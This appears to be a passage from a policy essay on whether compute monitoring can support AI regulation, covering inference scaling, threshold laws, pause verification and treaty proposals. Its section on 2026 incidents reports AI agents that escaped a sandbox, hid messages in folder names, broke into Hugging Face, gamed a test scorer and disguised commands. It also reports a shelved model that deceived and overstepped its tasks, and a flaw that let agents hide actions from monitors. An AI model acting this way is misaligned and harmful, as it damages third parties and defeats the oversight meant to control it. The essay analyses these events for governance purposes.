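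The run that trains an open model may still be large enough to detect, but chip records can't show whether the developer intends to publish the parameters, because the training looks the same either way. Many leading open models also come from Chinese companies, which no foreign regulator can order to report. According to Lawfare, DeepSeek tried to train V4 on Huawei chips, failed and went back to Nvidia's. It uses Huawei chips to run the finished model. The training therefore still involved a foreign supplier, but an American regulator can't rely on Nvidia's records to learn how much DeepSeek uses the model.

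### More computing power for each answer

A model can often do better if it works through a problem at length or tries it many times. Suppose it solves a hard programming problem in one attempt out of ten, and a program can check each solution. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88 per cent

The 20 attempts take 20 times the compute of one, but no extra training. This approach, called inference scaling, works best where correct answers are easy to recognise, so it helps more with software than with, say, long-term planning.

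*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical example, using round numbers rather than measurements, in which a capability that normally takes 10^26 FLOP of training takes only 10^24 if the model uses more compute per answer. A 90-day training run would then need 390 H100s instead of 39,000, and no current threshold would catch it. The EU's threshold and the revoked American one are both based on training compute alone.

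Using more compute at inference raises the cost of every answer, so a company with a million users has a good reason to train a better model instead. But someone who needs only one answer doesn't have that reason, and can afford a thousand attempts. This makes inference scaling more worrying for misuse than its cost to ordinary companies would suggest.

Reinforcement learning, much of which is inference, also moves compute away from one large pretraining run. It may happen months after pretraining and on another operator's machines. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on pretraining with one operator and 5 × 10^24 on reinforcement learning with another. The total is above the EU's threshold, but neither operator has seen a run that crosses it. If the developer started from somebody else's open-weight model, the second operator may be the only one that dealt with the developer. A single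 run split across many small sites would also be hard to add up, because each operator would see only part of it.

### Where heavy inference remains visible

Small-scale inference is practically impossible to monitor through chips. The 16 H100s from the earlier example could run an open model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter. At a tenth of their full speed, they would produce about 8,000 tokens a second, or nearly 700 million a day. That is enough for more than 130,000 attempts at a task each day, at 5,000 tokens per attempt. The machines would draw about as much power as a few homes with electric heating.

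Barnett points out that if a dangerous result takes much more inference than this, it may need a large cluster, which a monitoring scheme would already cover. A company that rents 39,000 H100s appears in the operator's billing records whatever it uses them for. A law could therefore impose duties based on a customer's total compute as well as on training. Most customers would exceed such a limit because their products are popular, so the regulator would need another way to identify dangerous customers.

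The company that serves a model handles the requests, so it can learn more than the company that rents out the chips. *Beyond Training* reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that fifteen already have a commercial basis. They work reasonably well when the company serving the model cooperates and the user isn't very sophisticated. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

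Barnett's greatest concern about inference is a model that can do AI research. Such a model could find more efficient training methods without anyone starting a large training run. If a laboratory used 100,000 chips this way, its suppliers could count the chips, but a regulator would have to ask the laboratory what it was using them for.

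## What would compute monitoring have shown in the AI incidents and pauses of 2026?

Records of chip use would probably have revealed nothing about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, or about the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve a new model in September. They could have helped an outsider check that summer's training pauses, but only if cloud operators had kept more detailed records than they need for billing. Everything here about what operators would have seen is inferred, because the accounts of these events come from OpenAI, its outside reviewers and the press.

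### The attack on Hugging Face

An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In July OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's August technical report, each agent was supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

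From 8 July, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the internal service that supplied their software packages, to reach the internet. They found exposed login credentials of Hugging Face users. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copied four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and one from the similar group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate by putting messages in the names of folders they created in Artifactory. They exchanged over 70,000 messages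 and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

### Would 1,200 agents have stood out?

A rough calculation suggests that they wouldn't have. Suppose each agent wrote 100 tokens a second without a break, using a model like the open one in the earlier example, which produces about 8,000 tokens a second on 16 H100s. The 1,200 agents then needed:

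1,200 × 100 ÷ 8,000 × 16 = 240 H100s

OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so this is roughly one chip in 7,000. The agents also had to process long transcripts, which could mean they needed several times as many chips. On the same assumptions, even 50,000 agents would have needed about 10,000 H100s, or about 0.6% of OpenAI's total.

The size of the job wouldn't have been suspicious, because OpenAI had started the test deliberately. An agent attacking Hugging Face uses its chips in much the same way as one solving its assigned task, and both look like ordinary inference. The messages were tiny, and the largest stolen file that OpenAI's report mentions was 731 megabytes, which is very little traffic for a data centre.

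A cloud operator's security logs might have been more useful than its records of chip use. On 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, other agents took control of part of OpenAI's cloud environment and opened some of it to internet traffic. An alert about unusual identity checks led OpenAI to investigate. If the operator ran the identity service, it probably had logs of the same activity. But the agents were using valid credentials, so to the operator this would have looked like a customer changing its own settings.

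The agents also ran code in a customer's container (a walled-off software environment) on Modal, a cloud service. Modal says its platform was not compromised. Modal's usage records would presumably have shown only that a customer's program was using compute.

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning when it announced a security incident on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. The name of OpenAI's Artifactory server also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing this security evidence and didn't need to know how many chips anyone had used.

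OpenAI had much better information than any cloud operator and still missed the danger. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't have to stop. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of Artifactory. Staff took that copy of the service offline and added protections, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

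A regulator with access to OpenAI's alerts could have asked questions two weeks before the attack. It would have needed the alerts themselves, because the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand how important the agents' communication was and might have reported nothing if asked for a summary.

Compute monitoring could still have helped before the attack. The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other OpenAI model involved, but only a few employees used it. A regulator that waited for new products would not have known it existed. An operator's record of a large training run could have prompted the regulator to ask what OpenAI had trained. This would have worked less well if OpenAI had made the research model by training an existing model further, since the extra run might have been too small to attract attention.

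Operators' records would also have been harder for the agents to falsify than OpenAI's own. Wijk and colleagues found that in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had disguised a command it ran, though only on a small scale. A cloud company's billing system was outside the agents' sandbox, and its records could have confirmed how long the agents ran, but not what they did.

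### The model that OpenAI shelved

At the end of September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, cites a Wall Street Journal (WSJ) report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the WSJ that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. It adds that the WSJ report didn't identify them.

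OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives an idea of how such findings come about. It describes a test of the earlier Astra model in which OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

A safety test looks like any other inference to an operator. Chip records might have shown that OpenAI had trained a large model and then run a lot of inference, but they would have looked the same if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed its tests.

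The records also couldn't have confirmed that OpenAI shelved the model. A company can delay releasing a model because it is unsafe, disappointing or too expensive to run. The company can also keep using the model internally, on the same chips that serve its customers.

A developer's own tests can miss problems too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model trained for long tasks after employees encountered new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests hadn't caught. A regulator that received only the test results would have missed these failures. A cloud operator would have missed them as well, because finding them required someone to use the model and read what it did, and cloud operators do neither.

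### What OpenAI paused

Stopping a training run changes how chips are used, so operators should be able to help establish whether a run has stopped. OpenAI's pauses were more complicated because each one stopped some kinds of work and let others continue. The table draws on *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI's incident report and later press reports.

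| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What continued or soon resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | Frontier-model inference in research clusters, if it could run code or use tools with internet access | Some of this work, under tighter controls |
| 25 July | All training and inference of the research model behind the attack and models derived from it | Work on other models |
| 7 August | Astra work that didn't meet stricter security requirements | Astra training and tests that did |
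| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research |
| Until 28 August | The largest reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| About 20 September to 1 October | Reinforcement learning and internal inference of frontier models | Tests of the new defences |

The September pause followed an incident in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October but OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. If operators had sent daily records to a regulator, the regulator might have noticed the restart three weeks before the public heard of it.

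Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Anthropic later announced a pause too.

### How an outsider could check a pause

Both companies rent most of their chips, so outside firms have some evidence of whether they keep such promises. Outside operators know much less about Google DeepMind and Meta, which mostly use their own or their parent company's data centres. To turn the evidence into a useful check, a regulator would need:

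1. A statement from the developer of which models, types of training and sizes of run it will stop, for how long and with what exceptions.
2. Records from the weeks before the pause, to show that the work was under way. In August OpenAI described its biggest reinforcement learning run as "planned", but in September it said that it had "restarted" the run. Earlier records could show whether the run had stopped or had never begun.
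3. Hourly records of which chips worked together, how heavily the developer used them and how much data they exchanged.
4. An account of what the chips did instead.
5. The same records from every operator the developer uses, since it could otherwise move the work from one to another.

Suppose a developer rents 100,000 H100s. It uses 60,000 to serve customers, 30,000 for one large reinforcement learning run and 10,000 for dozens of small experiments. It then pauses the large run for 11 days. To avoid paying for idle chips, it moves 12,000 of the 30,000 to serving customers, 10,000 to agents that test its defences and 8,000 to a single safety-training run. The developer is still billed for 100,000 chips, and all of them are still in use. Only records of which chips worked together would show that the large run had stopped.

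With those records, a regulator could also put a limit on any hidden training. If the biggest group still doing training has 8,000 chips and works at 40 per cent utilisation, then in 11 days it can perform at most:

8,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 950,000 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

The paused run would have used nearly four times as much. A promise to hold back the largest run is relatively easy to check because it concerns size. It is much harder to check a promise to stop training only certain models, or to stop training only on tasks that involve tools, because the chips perform much the same calculations either way.

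Reinforcement learning makes even the size limit unreliable, because much of it is inference, which the developer could continue on chips that it claims are serving customers. During reinforcement learning, the chips that produce answers regularly need updated parameters, which may take up a terabyte for a large model. Chips that serve a finished model don't need these updates, so an operator that recorded traffic between groups of chips might notice the difference. This wouldn't work if the developer only produced answers during the pause and trained on them afterwards.

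OpenAI's September pause had a similar complication. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* says the company used its strongest models to attack its own defences, in an effort it describes as high-compute. That work apparently took place during the pause, which was supposed to cover internal inference of frontier models. The exception was sensible because OpenAI needed to test the repairs before it resumed training. But an operator would have seen heavy inference either way and could not have told whether it was permitted testing or a violation of the pause.

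This kind of check would miss very small jobs. OpenAI staff had reported by 23 July that all work with the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they shut down another, little-used version that they had since found. If OpenAI needed several more days to find it, an operator looking only at chip use would have had almost no chance of doing so.

### Who can answer a regulator's questions?

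OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' actions and reasoning during reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the inference being monitored. An operator might notice the extra inference but would not learn whether the monitoring catches anything. In October METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

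Finding out what went wrong in an incident requires even more access. METR wants independent investigators to ask which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. According to The Decoder, METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months. METR's own review of the July attack was much narrower. It focused on one week, did not check OpenAI's account of how OpenAI had responded, and METR let OpenAI remove confidential information from the published report.

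The answers in the table are judgements based on these events and on the records each kind of firm normally has.

| Regulator's question | Chip makers | Cloud operators | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training? | No, only who bought the chips | Usually, for large customers on their own machines | Yes, for their own runs |
| How much compute are they using? | Only the most that the chips sold could provide | A good estimate for their own machines | Yes, but someone should check the figure |
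| Has training stopped? | No | Partly, for large runs and with detailed records | Yes, but they may overlook small jobs or have reasons to mislead |
| What can the model do? | No | No | Partly, through tests and actual use |
| Do the safeguards work? | No | No | Partly, and outside testers may find flaws they missed |
| What went wrong? | No | Rarely, though security logs may help | Often, if investigators can read the full records |

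## Should compute monitoring trigger developer oversight or replace it?

The best-known proposals for compute monitoring would use it to support developer oversight, either to choose which developers to examine or to check what they report. The EU and three American states already use training compute to decide which developers to oversee, but they rely on developers to report the figures. Supporters of a ban on large training runs would rely mainly on controlling the hardware. Some critics would instead regulate companies based on how much they spend, regardless of how much compute any one model uses.

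One example helps to compare these positions. Suppose a start-up that has never trained a large model rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days and runs them at 40 per cent of their peak speed. It can put this much compute into one model:

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,800,000 ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The start-up passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP on the 15th day. It would need 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws.

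### Compute as a first filter

Ideally, a regulator would choose which developers to oversee by how dangerous their models are. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler accept that compute is only a crude proxy for danger but think the alternatives work badly as a first filter. Risk estimates and tests of a model's abilities measure danger better but are much harder to carry out. The number of users, which indicates how much harm a failure could do, is unknown before release. By contrast, a developer can estimate training compute in advance at almost no cost.

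A compute threshold is also fairly hard to dodge. A developer can stay below it by training with less compute, but with the same methods it will usually get a weaker model, which suits the regulator. This argument weakens as methods improve. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also spares small companies the paperwork.

Heim and Koessler want officials to use a compute threshold to identify models that might be risky and to make developers spend money on understanding them. The choice of safeguards would then depend on test results. Doctors use age similarly when they decide whom to invite for cancer screening. Age is a poor guide to who has cancer, but it is easy to check, and doctors use the scan to decide who needs treatment. A regulator could demand some precautions from the start, provided the developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary.

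The filter suited the years when bigger pretraining runs were the main source of progress. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) notes that regulators could then find the leading companies by tracking compute and energy, and could roughly predict what the next model could do. Reinforcement learning has made this harder. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised counting only pretraining, because the later stages usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, and 14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) cited industry observers who put the later stages at 10 to 20 per cent of total compute, a share that many observers expected to grow.

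Lawmakers have chosen to count the later stages too. That is probably right, because otherwise a developer could move work out of pretraining to stay below the threshold.

### How the EU and three American states use thresholds

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The start-up would have all these duties if it offered its model in the EU.

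The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, according to the Center for Data Innovation. The threshold was still 10^25 in April 2026, and Ansari cited a proposal to raise it to 10^26 and review it regularly. The start-up would be exempt at 10^26.

California, New York and Illinois already use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in their AI laws. *California SB 53* (2025) came first. New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that had used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million in compute. New York then adopted California's definition instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

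All three states reserve the heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table shows the division in New York and Illinois, based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

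| Duty | Any developer above 10^26 FLOP | Developer that also has revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Report on risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |
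| File a statement that names its owners | No | New York only |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | No | Illinois only, from 2028 |

In Illinois, the revenue threshold therefore adds to the compute threshold rather than replacing it. Under SB 315, a company that never trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has no duties, even if it has $10 billion of revenue, and a company that does train one but has no revenue has only the lighter duties. The law adds up the revenue of companies under common control, so a laboratory can't avoid the heavier duties by moving its sales to a sister company. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that neither California nor New York requires the annual audits.

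Revenue is a reasonable measure of who can afford an auditor, but it doesn't reliably identify who might build something dangerous, because a start-up can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. At 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the start-up with 20,000 chips has no duties in any of the three states. If it kept training for 145 days, it would have one of the largest models in the world. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says only a handful exceed 10^26 FLOP today. Even then, neither New York nor Illinois would require the start-up to publish its risk assessments. New York's penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, also apply only to the large developers.

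The duty to report incidents is narrow. In both states, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a developer would probably have to report a similar attack only if it fell under that exception.

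### Checking the developer's figures

All these laws rely on developers to calculate their own compute and report it honestly. Ansari found no independent technical check on reported compute in the EU's law, the revoked US order or Britain's voluntary scheme. An auditor in Illinois could ask for a developer's compute records, but a developer that claims to be below 10^26 doesn't need an auditor, so audits will miss developers that avoid the requirement by under-reporting their compute.

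Heim and colleagues propose that cloud operators keep records that a regulator could compare with the developer's report. Tax authorities similarly compare a worker's tax return with what the employer says it paid. The worker could still cheat on other income, but lying about wages becomes pointless. The records would cover any customer, domestic or foreign, that uses enough compute to train a frontier model.

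Suppose the start-up tells a regulator that its model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Its operator's bills show that it used 20,000 chips for 90 days, which at full speed would have performed about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The regulator therefore also needs measurements of the chips' average speed. An average below 64 per cent of peak would put the model under 10^26 FLOP. If the start-up had reported nothing, the bills would still give the regulator a reason to contact it.

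If the start-up had rented 10,000 chips from each of two operators, each operator would have seen a customer well below the American threshold, and someone would have had to combine the two accounts to find the total.

New York could make a modest start without a new law. Its RAISE Act office decides what goes into the statement that large developers must file, so it could apparently ask them to name their cloud operators. The office would then know which operators' records to request for those developers, if it had the power to request them.

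Heim and colleagues present their scheme as a complement to rules on developers. Checking whether a model crossed 10^25 FLOP would have little point if crossing that threshold had no consequences for the developer.

### Banning large training runs

Barnett thinks some future models will be so dangerous that nobody should train them. He includes models that are harmless in themselves but could help build harmful successors. A safety test would come too late, because a model is easy to copy once it exists. Even if a government deleted every copy, it might be unable to prove that to a rival.

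Barnett proposes banning training above a compute limit and keeping all large clusters in monitored data centres. The plan is based on a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. Each country could check that its rivals complied. Companies could keep using existing models, and small training runs could continue. If countries didn't trust the monitoring, they could show one another everything that ran on their chips. As a last resort, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm it.

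Hardware control can handle most of the enforcement because the ban limits only the size of a training run. An inspector who finds an oversized run doesn't have to know what the model can do or how carefully its developer tests it. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, for example, the start-up could train one model on its 20,000 chips for 14 days before it had to stop. It could spend the rest of the 90 days running existing models.

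But Barnett thinks that for the restraint to last more than a few months, governments would need his proposed restrictions on research, including regular interviews with researchers, as well as controls on chips. A government might struggle to hide the recruitment of top researchers for a secret programme, but states may refuse to open their classified programmes to inspectors. The plan that relies most on hardware would therefore require far closer monitoring of individual researchers than the American state laws do.

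Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar regime, with limits built into chips, a global register and licences for large-scale use. They reject safety tests as the main trigger because a test can't detect a danger nobody has thought of. Instead, they would use tests to adjust the compute limit, which regulators could lower whenever a model reached a given level of ability with less compute than before.

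The argument for a ban depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, expect continued development with light regulation to end very badly, possibly in human extinction. They want governments to build the means to stop AI development now and eventually to use them, perhaps for decades. They argue that even people who doubt this forecast should want to be able to stop. This is partly persuasive, but building that ability would already mean putting monitors in data centres and getting rival powers to accept inspections. Barnett and Scher list difficulty and delayed benefits among the drawbacks of a halt, which they say is not a complete strategy.

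### Making access to chips depend on regulation

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also borrows from nuclear treaties, but he would use chip controls to spread developer oversight. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified rules could import the most advanced chips. Within a country, a developer that refused oversight could not build up a large stock of chips.

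The rules would apply mainly to developers. A developer would notify its government before a frontier training run and, in time, submit a risk assessment or even wait for approval. Regulators could delay the release of a model that did badly in independent tests. Data centres would report how their chips were used and accept audits. An auditor might send coded queries to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn nothing else about what the chip was doing.

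If its country had certified rules, the start-up could rent its 20,000 chips there and train under supervision. Otherwise, the chips should never have reached the country, though smugglers might have brought some in.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, while each export-controlled nuclear-related good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But a threat to withhold chips has less force against a country that makes its own, and China already makes enough to train very large models. Belfield also assumes that more compute will keep producing better models, which would let regulators concentrate on five to ten companies. He says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if scaling stopped working or methods improved enough to make huge clusters unnecessary.

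### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulators should focus on the company and give much less weight to how any particular model was made. Their main example is OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024. It beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly used less than 10^26 FLOP. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-sized o1 in those fields.

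They also think no definition of training compute will work well for long. Suppose a developer uses one model to write millions of practice problems for the next. Does the compute used to write them count? If a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy, does the repeated work count twice? If a model keeps learning while customers use it, does all that use count as training? Lawmakers could settle each question, but those in different states might settle it differently, so the same model could be covered in one state and exempt in another.

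Some dangers have little to do with any single model. A developer might let a spy steal a training method, hire a saboteur or quietly abolish its own safety committee. Hundreds of small models working together might be more dangerous than one large model. Similarly, regulators oversee banks partly at the company level because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a safe product risky.

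Ball and Ramakrishnan draft an example of a law for any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. The company would have to report any dangerous abilities it had found, both at regular intervals and before major decisions. It could divide its work into models however it liked, because no duty would depend on what counted as a new model. If it split itself into smaller firms to stay below the threshold, courts could treat them as one, as they already do in other fields.

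The start-up would probably be exempt. If it pays $2.50 an hour for each chip, its 90 days of training would cost about $108 million, and even a full year's rent would be $438 million. A year's rent for the chips alone would pass $1 billion only if the price exceeded $5.70 an hour. Ball and Ramakrishnan would count this exemption as an advantage, because they want to spare new companies and save officials' time for the five to ten American firms at the frontier.

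Their claim that companies change much more slowly than models is less convincing. Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars if trends continued. Companies well behind the frontier could then spend more than $1 billion a year. Officials would therefore need to revise a spending limit too, though they would find the figures easy to understand.

Suppliers' records would be very useful under such a law. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that the limit could apply only to spending on compute. A regulator could see what a customer paid from a cloud operator's invoices, without estimating chip speed or numerical precision or knowing how the customer divided the chips among models. Invoices from several operators are also easy to add up.

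A law can also combine the two approaches. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe one that would apply to any developer with a model above 10^26 FLOP but cover the company's activities as a whole, which they call a sensible intermediate step. The New York and Illinois laws already come close to this. Compute determines whether they apply, but a large developer's plan must also cover its internal governance and its own use of its models.

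### Private certifiers

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes leaving much of the inspection to private certifiers that the government licenses and oversees. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met a certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing their models. Several certifiers would compete, with safeguards against competing on leniency. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with AI and thinks rival certifiers would discover better methods.

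The start-up might join to reassure its first customers. If it stayed out, it could still be sued, but lawsuits are a weak threat to a company with few assets, which could go bankrupt before paying for a disaster. A voluntary scheme is therefore likely to attract careful companies and those with a lot to lose. Compute records would not help a certifier inspect a developer that had never joined.

A compulsory alternative is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules bind every frontier developer. Lawfare reports that the US executive branch is considering one. Members could appeal against its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body or that its rules would be stifling. It would also need a way to decide who counts as a frontier developer, which raises the question of thresholds again.

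### Where the positions part

The biggest disagreement is about whether to stop dangerous training or make it safe. Inspectors for a government that wants to stop it mostly need to know the size of a run, but a government that wants developers to test their models and guard them well can use size only to decide which developers to visit. Barnett says that his measures are less useful to governments that would accept lower levels of assurance, and that close monitoring of training may not suit rules based on lawsuits or company reports. The treaty and the state laws therefore address different problems, and the success of one would be little evidence that the other works.

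The number of developers matters too. If there are only ten, officials can list them by name, and a compute threshold adds little except a warning when an eleventh appears. That warning could be valuable, because a list of well-known companies would not include a new start-up. If hundreds of developers can build dangerous models, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they have no very good answer. They think strict limits on owning powerful models would threaten personal liberty, so they would rather spend heavily on protecting hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure from misuse. A compute threshold would also miss these developers if their models took too little compute to reach it.

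Writers on this question also differ in how much they trust developers' reports. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect the public to depend on developers for most of its knowledge of AI risks for the foreseeable future. They therefore oppose any law that would apply only after a developer found a dangerous ability in its own model, because such a law would reward developers for not looking. Heim and colleagues trust developers' reports less and want a second source. In a treaty between rivals, neither side would trust the other's reports, so independent measurement would be essential.

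A second source of information is probably most useful for checking new developers. Officials who have dealt with Google or OpenAI for years can compare a new report with earlier ones and with what former employees and outside testers say. When a start-up reports its first large training run, officials have none of these to check it against, but they could ask the start-up's cloud operator for its billing records.
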